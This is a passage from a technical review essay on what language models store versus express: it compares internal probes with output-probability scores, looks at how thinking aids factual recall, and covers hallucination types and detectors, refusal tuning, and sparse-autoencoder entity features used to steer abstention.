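*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows why such a comparison is important. Small models wrote conclusions to logical arguments, and ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The models often wrote fragments, which are easy to spot. The names of authors and record labels probably offer fewer such clues.

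*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a somewhat similar result with two probes. One learned to predict the correct option, and the other learned to predict the model's choice. The first was more accurate than the model on every benchmark, and the second often predicted the model's choices with over 90% accuracy. The hidden states therefore contained information about both the correct option and the model's choice, even when the model chose wrongly. But the first probe also learned from correct answers, so the objection about training still applies.

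Villuri and colleagues' second criticism is that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B logical premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It answered "yes" in all 1,200 cases, although half of the conclusions did not follow. Still, it favoured "yes" more strongly when the conclusion was valid, and the strength of this preference distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. Changing only the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, an improvement of only 0.08 over the output probabilities. For Qwen3-8B, the improvement was less than 0.01.

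A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K doesn't depend on one. P(True) can rank answers perfectly even if the model would accept all of them. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with the kind of output score that Villuri and colleagues recommend, and the probe still did considerably better for Gemma. The papers may disagree because their tasks differ. The logic problems give the model everything it needs in the prompt, whereas naming a person's spouse requires a stored fact. But the shrinking advantage in larger models is a good reason not to assume that frontier models also have a gap of 40%. *Inside-Out* tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

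### Recognising an answer and producing it

Another objection is that ranking a supplied answer is easier than producing one. *RankAlign* (2025) explains that a model answering a question must select from an enormous number of possible answers, while a model checking an answer may only have to choose between "yes" and "no".

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. Frontier models show a similar pattern with real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score about half the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time.

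This could explain why P(True) did better than the answer's output probability. It can't explain why the probe did better than P(True), because both judge a supplied answer. It also limits what we should conclude from a high K. A model that ranks the true answer above hundreds of its own mistakes can recognise the answer in a demanding test, but it may still be unable to answer the question.

Comparing recognition with accuracy can be misleading when the two are measured on different scales. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public, and identified entities that appeared in the text exactly once. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 54% of multiple-choice questions about these entities correctly, and the 32-billion-parameter version answered 68%. A probe that separated correct from incorrect answers scored 84% for both versions. Ye and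 colleagues conclude that the model stores rare facts that it fails to express, and that the gap between what it stores and what it expresses narrows with size.

These figures don't show that the model had stored 84% of the facts. Guessing would score 25% on the questions but about 50% on the probe's task, and Ye and colleagues warn that their measures aren't directly comparable. The probe also scored about the same for frequently mentioned entities (82%) as for those mentioned once, which would be strange if it measured how much the model had stored. The probe may instead detect when the model is unsure. The pairwise definition avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question, and general uncertainty about the question shouldn't favour one answer over another.

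### The scores nobody tried

By definition, knowledge is hidden only if the internal score beats *every* external score. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores, each with one prompt wording. They also tried asking models to state their confidence as a number, but dropped this after poor results in early experiments. One could test other external scores by averaging P(True) over several phrasings, showing the model some worked examples first, or letting it reason before it judges the answer.

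The last of these seems particularly promising. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, thinking raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the logic problems to 90%, about the same as the probe's accuracy without thinking. So the model could express the information in its answers when it was able to think first. A better external score might similarly reduce the 40% gap, though a better probe could also widen it. That gap is best treated as the difference between particular scoring methods, not as the fraction of its knowledge that a model leaves unstated.

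Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that the model can recall only in the right context, which in WikiProfile is the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. On this account, the model can express the fact but doesn't recall it when asked a short question, because the question is too different from the text where the model learned it.

This explanation is more ordinary than one in which the model holds a fact that can't reach its output. It also fits the definition in *Inside-Out*. A prompt containing a Wikipedia passage is still a prompt, so the answer probabilities it produces are an external score. If they ranked the answers as well as the probe did, the knowledge would no longer count as hidden.

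The two studies used different models and facts, so we don't know whether this would work for the 9% of questions whose answers the models never generated. Giving the models suitable passages for those questions would be a direct test. Like WikiProfile's encoding test, it would need a control for guessing from clues in the passage.

### How thinking brings facts out

Thinking lets a model generate some of this context for itself. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, models trained to think recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know without thinking, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mainly helps models find facts they have already stored.

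When prompted to reason first, models without such training recovered less. Based on the published profiles, GPT-4.1 recovered about 34% of its encoded but unknown facts, and Gemma 3 27B about 21%.

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. It improved GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2.

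Part of the recovery may come from near misses, because some facts that narrowly failed WikiProfile's strict test for knowledge would probably pass on a second attempt even without thinking. Near misses are likely to be more common among encoded facts, which would exaggerate the contrast with facts the model hasn't stored. But Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made correct answers more consistent, so more varied guessing is not a good explanation for the improvement.

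Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the same effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which let users turn thinking on or off. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions on the same four relations as *Inside-Out*. For each question, they sampled up to 100 answers and measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct.

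Thinking improved pass@*k* for every model on both sets of questions. The advantage often grew with more attempts, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled the score. Thinking therefore seems to produce some correct answers that the model would almost never give otherwise. If it only made already likely answers more likely, we would expect scores without thinking to catch up as the number of attempts increased. A hundred attempts also allow many lucky guesses, especially when the answer is a year, so the improvement on the first attempt is important evidence too.

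About 90% of SimpleQA-Verified questions require only one fact, and thinking helped with these about as much as with more complex ones. So the improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from breaking a complicated question into steps.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues identify two mechanisms. The first is a computational buffer. Each token a model generates requires another pass through its layers, and later tokens can use the resulting hidden states, so extra tokens might help even if their content is useless. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

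Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other questions. Repeating the phrase also worked better than using it only once in Gemini's thinking mode, which shows that the additional tokens matter and that the gain doesn't come from the mode alone. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler generally helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then reduced accuracy.

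In one example, Gemini answered that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. With either normal thinking or the repeated phrase, it gave the correct year, 2018. The normal thinking contained no relevant facts, only a restatement of the question and a plan to search for the answer.

The second mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts from Gemini's thinking, removed any that repeated the question or directly gave the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking turned off. These facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@*k* and worked considerably better than meaningless text of similar length.

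For example, when Gemini answered without thinking, it named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. When it thought first, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly when the researchers gave it that list with the statement identifying the tenth king removed. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

Some of this benefit may come from recognition. The researchers removed statements that connected the answer to the question, but the answer's name could still appear elsewhere in the list. When it did, Gemini might only have had to pick out the right name. Removing every mention of the answer would separate recognition from priming, but it would also remove some legitimate related facts.

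Priming can also mislead a model, because the facts it recalls may be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, Gemini's final answer was correct 41% of the time when all the checked facts in its thinking were true, and 26% of the time when at least one was false. On the four-relation questions, the figures were 71% and 32%. Difficult questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

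They estimated that choosing only attempts with correct intermediate facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, they checked the facts with web search, so the model could not achieve this improvement from its stored knowledge alone.

### What thinking cannot recover

Other experiments support the basic finding but also show its limits. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that thinking raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved only from 11.8% to 12.7%. It may have stored too few facts for thinking to help, or it may have been worse at using its thinking.

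Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct trivia answers reached after thinking. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose further, to 70.0%, but its accuracy on the original SimpleQA rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that chance could explain. Better thinking apparently helps little on questions this difficult for the model.

More thinking doesn't always help either. Davidson and colleagues found that increasing frontier models' reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often they correctly stated stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. This needn't conflict with *Thinking to Recall*, which mainly compared thinking with no thinking. The first few hundred tokens may provide most of the benefit, and there may be few related facts to help a model recall a particular set of lottery numbers.

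## Are answers true when the model knows the entity well?

A model can know a lot about an entity and still get some facts about it wrong. KEEN's scores correlate with the share of claims in a biography that Wikipedia supports, but that share is an average over many claims. To trust one answer about a well-known person, we would need a signal that separates the model's true answers from its false ones.

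### The hope of reading truth from hidden states

Early work suggested that hidden states contain such a signal. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) argues that a model must represent whether a sentence is true in order to predict what comes next. For example, a text that contains "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this a misconception. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and trained a small neural network to tell them apart using a model's hidden states. On topics the network had not seen in training, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

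The network did worse on sentences the model had written itself, which are the ones that matter for catching errors. On 245 sentences written by OPT, its best accuracy was 64%, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell adjusted the cut-off between true and false.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a linear probe distinguishes a model's right answers from its wrong ones depends heavily on which token it reads. The probe works best on the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.85 at the exact answer, 0.71 at the end of the reply, and 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had answered.

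But these probes generalised poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a much simpler signal, the model's score for the least likely token in its answer. They did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several separate signals of truth rather than a universal one.

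*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports a more optimistic result. Probes trained on many datasets at once worked on new tasks, and the paper interprets this as evidence of a shared representation of truth. The two results are compatible, because a probe trained on a single dataset can rely on that dataset's quirks, and training on varied datasets makes this harder.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the problem isn't only in the probes. The researchers altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a failure to transfer can't explain any decline. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on Azaria and Mitchell's statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the wording became less like ordinary text.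 Some decline is expected, since a misspelt name gives the model less information. But the separation between true and false statements clearly depends on more than whether the model has stored the fact.

### Why a false answer can look like a true one

Cheang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue instead that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it associates with the entity. What it recalls is often true, so a probe that detects recall can appear to detect truth, but it will fail when the model recalls something false.

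They therefore sort answers into three groups:

- **Factual associations** are correct answers, such as that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu.
- **Associated hallucinations** are wrong answers that depend strongly on what the model has stored about the subject, such as that Obama was born in Chicago.
- **Unassociated hallucinations** are wrong answers that depend on it only weakly, such as that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

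The mistake is easy to make. The paper's own example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and later taught in Chicago.

To decide which group a wrong answer belongs to, Cheang and colleagues block attention from the tokens of the subject's name, so that later tokens can't use what the model has gathered there. They then compare the model's probabilities for the next token before (*P*) and after (*Q*) the change. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

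JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*x*) ln[*Q*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)],

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*. It is zero if blocking changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Here are two examples, treating all other tokens as a single alternative (the numbers are made up):

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
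| Obama: "Chicago" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| Johnston: "Portland" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

The threshold is the average divergence over all correct answers. Wrong answers above it are classed as associated hallucinations, and those below it as unassociated. This threshold is demanding because some correct answers also fall below it. The "unassociated" group will therefore include errors that depend somewhat on the subject, though less than a typical correct answer does.

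These are the resulting counts:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual associations | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up only 16% of LLaMA's errors. But if a filter removed every unassociated hallucination and nothing else, 1,406 of the remaining 4,912 answers (29%) would still be wrong.

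All 12,293 questions ask for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, even though the examples are about cities. An associated hallucination in this data is probably something like another relative's name. We don't know whether the proportions would be similar for films or companies.

### How well do detectors handle each kind of error?

Cheang and colleagues trained probes to separate 1,000 correct answers from 1,000 wrong ones, using either associated or unassociated hallucinations as the wrong ones. They also tested two signals that don't involve hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B:

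| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal detects unassociated hallucinations well but associated ones poorly. For associated hallucinations, the answer's probability and the subject's popularity are no better than guessing. The pattern is the same for Mistral.

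The first row is especially relevant to KEEN, which also uses three layers of hidden states at the last token of the name. Such a probe can detect when LLaMA knows too little about someone to answer, but it is much less useful for judging whether LLaMA's answers about people it does know are true.

Comparing repeated answers doesn't solve the problem either. Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and used the agreement between them to detect hallucinations. The AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago tends to answer Chicago every time, even when that is wrong.

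Unassociated hallucinations may be easier to detect because their hidden states resemble one another. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the hidden states at the last token have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations, but only about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations (1 means two vectors point in exactly the same direction). When little information arrives from the name, the hidden state mostly reflects the question template, which is the same for every name.

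The templates could also make detection look easier than it is. Cheang and colleagues do not report how the four relations divide among the three groups. If LLaMA gets birth dates right more often than mothers' names, a probe could separate right answers from wrong ones partly by identifying the question template.

### Does the labelling build in the result?

In one experiment, Cheang and colleagues show that blocking attention from the name at particular layers disrupts associated hallucinations about as much as correct answers. They acknowledge that this is to be expected, because they defined associated hallucinations by their sensitivity to such blocking.

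They cite two other interventions as independent support: corrupting the hidden states at the name and corrupting those at the last token. Both also disrupt associated hallucinations and correct answers to a similar degree. But corrupting the name changes the information that attention carries forward, so an answer sensitive to one intervention will usually be sensitive to the other. I consider this weaker confirmation than they do.

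The gap between the two columns of AUROCs also comes partly from sorting the errors by how much they depend on the subject. Suppose hidden states revealed only this dependence, and correct answers usually depend on the subject a lot. Errors with little dependence would then be easy to detect, and errors with a lot of dependence would be hard to detect.

However, the AUROC for associated hallucinations could have been higher than 0.69 under this labelling. If LLaMA's hidden states contained a strong signal of truth, separate from recall, a probe trained on these errors should have detected it. A better probe might still do so, since this one used only the last layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues usually got their best results from middle to later layers.

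In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem more thoroughly. They divided wrong answers into those a model repeats and those that vary. For example, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays. Disagreement between samples was much worse at detecting repeated errors than varying ones, with an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 lower. But that comparison uses agreement both to define the groups and to detect the errors. When they instead measured differences in the wording or meaning of the full responses, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, though it remained positive for all four models on all three datasets.

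Applying the threshold to correct answers too would test Cheang and colleagues' account. If hidden states reflect recall rather than truth, correct answers that depend little on the subject, such as lucky guesses, should have hidden states similar to those of unassociated hallucinations. If a probe could separate the two, it would be detecting something closer to truth.

### Errors about popular people

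Cheang and colleagues also divided LLaMA's answers into three groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views:

| Popularity | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Questions about popular people get far more correct answers, but also more associated hallucinations. These rise from about 1% of all errors in the least popular group to 29% in the most popular. Since users probably ask mostly about well-known subjects, Cheang and colleagues argue that these hallucinations could be a substantial part of the errors users see.

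That seems right, but even in the highest group, unassociated hallucinations are more than twice as common as associated ones. A famous person may have an obscure mother, and a model that has read thousands of pages about that person may still have to guess the mother's name. A model can therefore make both kinds of error about a well-known entity, and current detectors are good at finding only one of them.

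### Training a model to decline

One way to reduce false answers is to fine-tune a model to abstain when it would otherwise be wrong, which Cheang and colleagues call refusal tuning. They trained one version of LLaMA to abstain on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations and another to abstain on 1,000 associated ones. They also trained both versions to keep giving 1,000 correct answers.

The table shows how often each version abstained on new questions, with 200 of each kind:

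| Questions the original model got | Trained on unassociated | Trained on associated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, unassociated | 82% | 23.5% |
| Wrong, associated | 28% | 33% |
| Right | 29.5% | Not stated |

The first version learned to abstain on new unassociated hallucinations, but it abstained on associated ones no more often than on questions it had originally answered correctly. It also lost nearly three in ten of those correct answers. The second version did badly even on the kind of error it had been trained on.

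Cheang and colleagues explain that unassociated hallucinations share a recognisable pattern in the hidden states, which the model can learn to connect with abstaining. Associated hallucinations have no common pattern, and their hidden states overlap with those of correct answers. This explanation fits the detection results, but the experiment used a light form of fine-tuning for a single pass through 2,000 examples, so more training might improve the 33%.

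### Wrong answers despite knowing the facts

A model can produce an associated hallucination without having stored the right answer. For example, it may link Obama with Chicago but not have stored that he was born in Honolulu. Other studies therefore classify errors by whether the model can produce the right answer under different conditions.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reword each question without adding hints and vary the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If no version does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. The term "semantic illusion" comes from the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", which many people answer "two" even though they know it was Noah.

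Requiring only one correct answer is a lenient test of knowledge. Among the questions classed as semantic illusions, the median rate of correct answers over 30 rewordings was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model, so some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses.

They retested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. Their most useful finding is that the detection methods flag replies that openly express doubt more often than confident errors. Readers can see the doubt in "I'm not sure, but maybe 1962" without a detector. A test that counts such replies as hallucinations therefore overstates how well a detector catches confident errors. For confabulations, signals from inside the model were more informative than those from its output.

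A model can also know the relevant facts and fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, only one of whom fits the question. It also asked about the decisive fact for each scientist separately. A Claude model in a setting labelled "Claude-low" got both separate questions right in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These wrong choices accounted for 61% of all its errors. The figures imply an error rate of about 40% when the model missed at least one of the facts, roughly twice the rate when it knew both.

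*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that errors a model makes despite knowing the answer also differ internally from errors it makes because it lacks the knowledge. The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly, then found harmless prompt changes that led it to answer wrongly. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's hidden states, reduced these errors by up to 22%, but reduced errors on questions the model had consistently failed by less than 8%. We would expect this if steering can help a model use a fact it knows but can't supply a missing one.

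### Is it better to wait for the answer?

A signal read before the model answers can be used to skip generating the answer, or to send the question to a search engine instead. But it can't depend on which answer the model gives, and Orgad and colleagues' results on TriviaQA suggest that this makes it less predictive. Moving the probe from the end of the question to the exact answer raised the AUROC by 0.09 for Mistral and 0.06 for Llama 3.

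Brzezinka's second study compared a familiarity probe, read at the end of the prompt, with several methods that need finished answers. The strongest of these was semantic entropy. To calculate it, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose a model gives Honolulu three times, in slightly different words, and Chicago twice. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.67. If it gives Chicago all five times, the entropy is zero, which wrongly suggests that the answer is safe.

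The test covered 240 real and 80 invented Polish entities per model, with five answers for each entity. Brzezinka used every method as a gate, meaning a rule for choosing which questions the model should answer. Each gate ranks the entities from most to least trusted. Its score is the average of the error rates when the model answers questions about only the first entity, the first two, and so on up to all 320. A lower score means a better gate.

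| Model | Error with no gate | Average error, probe | Average error, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 84.1% | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| PLLuM-12B | 92.2% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 60.0% | 71.2% | 38.1% |

Semantic entropy's average over the four models is much better than the probe's, at 70.8% compared with 79.7%, but nearly all of the difference comes from Gemma. Without Gemma, the averages are 81.7% for semantic entropy and 82.5% for the probe. The probe's average over these three models is better than those of the other methods Brzezinka tested, which used the hidden states of finished answers, although one of them did slightly better on PLLuM. That's a good result for a signal that needs only one pass through the model, since semantic entropy needs five answers and another model to group them.

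None of these gates makes the models reliable on such obscure entities. Qwen3 was right about so few of the real entities that even a perfect gate would let few answers through.

### How Gemma's abstentions distorted the comparison

Gemma was the only one of the four models that abstained, and the language model grading the answers often marked Gemma's abstentions as correct. Brzezinka reports in one place that this happened about 88% of the time, but a later recheck of the answers about real entities implies 60% (327 of 543). Either rate is high enough to distort the results.

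Gemma abstained mostly on unfamiliar names, and abstentions counted as correct. Many entities with low familiarity scores were therefore marked correct, while more familiar ones that Gemma described wrongly were marked as errors. On real entities, the probe's AUROC for predicting wrong answers fell to 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Lower familiarity seemed to predict correct answers, even though the probe was good at separating real entities from invented ones.

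The same mistake made semantic entropy look better at predicting correct answers than it was. Five abstentions all mean the same thing, so their entropy is low, and the grader labelled them correct.

When Brzezinka left out the abstentions, Gemma's error rate rose from 60% to about 90%. The gates' average error rates were then between 83% and 93%, so none of them clearly helped. Gemma was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 entities it answered questions about, which is too few to show whether the probe or semantic entropy is better.

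### Finding invented entities in long answers

The methods so far assume a short answer with one fact to check. A long reply may contain dozens of names, dates and citations, some of them invented. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag the invented ones as the model writes them.

They prompted models for detailed answers about subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label each entity in the answers as supported or not. At token *i*, the probe takes the hidden state **h**ᵢ from a layer near the end of the model and computes

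score(*i*) = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*),

where σ is the same sigmoid that KEEN uses, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. This makes sense because an error may lie in a single token. In "born in 2002", for instance, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong.

They also trained a stronger version that makes small adjustments to the model's own weights, using a method called LoRA. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

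| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The probes' advantage over semantic entropy is largest on long answers. Unlike semantic entropy, the probes had labelled examples to learn from, but the HealthBench result shows that what they learned carries over to a new kind of question. Training on long answers was important, because probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones.

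A probe could also detect errors in text that another model wrote, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text. So it probably relies mostly on signs of error that several models can recognise, and only a little on what the writing model knows.

The labels are fairly noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in passages based on Wikipedia, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The researchers counted an entity as invented when the search found too little information about it, so the probe may have learned to flag some real but obscure entities.

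Even the stronger probe makes too many mistakes to rely on. If 20 of the 100 entities in a long answer were invented, the LoRA probe, set to wrongly flag 10% of real entities, would catch about 14 of the invented ones and wrongly flag 8 of the 80 real ones. Obeso and colleagues also used their probes to stop Llama-3.3-70B mid-answer and make it abstain on some SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy improved on the questions it still answered, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

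The method is also likely to struggle with associated hallucinations such as "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", which states a false relation between two real entities rather than inventing one. Obeso and colleagues recognise this limit. Their labels sometimes cover a whole false phrase instead of a name, so the probes may catch some of these errors. Testing the probes separately on associated and unassociated hallucinations would show how many of each they miss.

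## What inside the model turns an unfamiliar name into a refusal?

The hidden states of Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-12B all separate real Polish names from invented ones, but in Brzezinka's tests only Gemma ever abstained. A signal of unfamiliarity is therefore not enough, and something must also connect it to the decision to abstain. Researchers look for this connection by changing a model's activations while it runs and checking whether it still answers.

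### Splitting a hidden state into features

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because a model seems to spread each property over many numbers. Researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate these properties. It describes a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary.

The SAE first turns the hidden state **x** into a long list of activations **a**, one for each feature:

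**a** = JumpReLU(**xW** + **b**),

where training sets **W** and **b**, and JumpReLU changes every value below a learned threshold to zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction **d** by its activation and adds up the results, along with a constant **c**:

**x** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + **c**.

Training minimises

‖**x** − reconstruction‖² + λ × number of active features.

The second term penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, the SAE might represent the hidden state at the end of "LeBron James" as 30 × basketball + 12 × American + 9 × familiar name (the numbers and labels are made up). Researchers infer each feature's label from the texts that activate it, because the SAE doesn't provide labels.

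### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues used a public collection of SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had each model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

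They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for unknown entities is

score = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active.

For known entities, the two shares change places. The researchers wanted features that work for every type of entity, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. Here are two candidates for an unknown-entity feature (the numbers are made up):

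| Entity type | Feature A: unknown | Feature A: known | Feature A: score | Feature B: unknown | Feature B: known | Feature B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 70% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Films | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 65% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Cities | 30% | 20% | 0.10 | 60% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Songs | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 65% | 15% | 0.50 |

Feature A has the higher average, but it hardly works for cities. Its lowest score is 0.10 and feature B's is 0.50, so B ranks higher under this method. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

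The unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on four invented or altered names: the player Wilson Brown, "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The feature might just respond to something odd about these names. But unknown-entity features were also more active than usual on 283 real songs released after the models' training. Brzezinka recommends this kind of control, and the result makes odd spelling a less likely explanation.

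Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two Gemma 2 2B features on 800 entities that were not used to choose them. The known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature with 0.75. This test also leaves out the entities in between, which would presumably be harder to classify.

### Steering Gemma 2

Steering with a feature means adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state:

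**x** → **x** + α**d**.

Ferrando and colleagues did this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, at the last token of the name and the tokens that mark the end of the question. They used α values between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity feature raised Gemma's abstention rate from a modest level to almost 100%. It also made Gemma abstain on a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature lowered the abstention rate, but by a smaller amount. Gemma normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when this feature was added.

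The researchers also tried removing the unknown-entity direction. They changed every weight matrix **M** that writes to the hidden states, so that no layer could write anything along the direction **d** (here scaled to length 1):

**M** → **M** − **Md**ᵀ**d**.

Abstentions then fell sharply. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar patterns, but the effects were weaker.

The SAEs came from the base model, before Google trained it to chat and to abstain. The same directions still affected abstention in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training connected abstention to a mechanism the base model already had for recognising entities.

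Che and Li repeated the main steering experiment on 400 questions, and abstentions rose from 33% to 79%. Much of the remaining gap to 100% comes from the method of counting abstentions. For the 79% figure, a language model read each answer and did not count it as an abstention if it also gave a substantive answer. Ferrando and colleagues instead searched the answers for set phrases, and by that rule Che and Li's steered model abstained 92% of the time.

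### What the features do to recall

Attention is split among many units called heads, and a few of them carry most of the facts from a name to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that two such heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, attend much more to known names than to unknown ones.

Steering also changed the heads' attention. Adding the unknown-entity feature at a known name reduced their attention to it, and adding the known-entity feature increased their attention. So the unknown-entity feature could cause abstention either by directly favouring words such as "Unfortunately" or by stopping the facts from reaching the end of the prompt, so that the model can't use them to answer. The steering results don't distinguish between these explanations.

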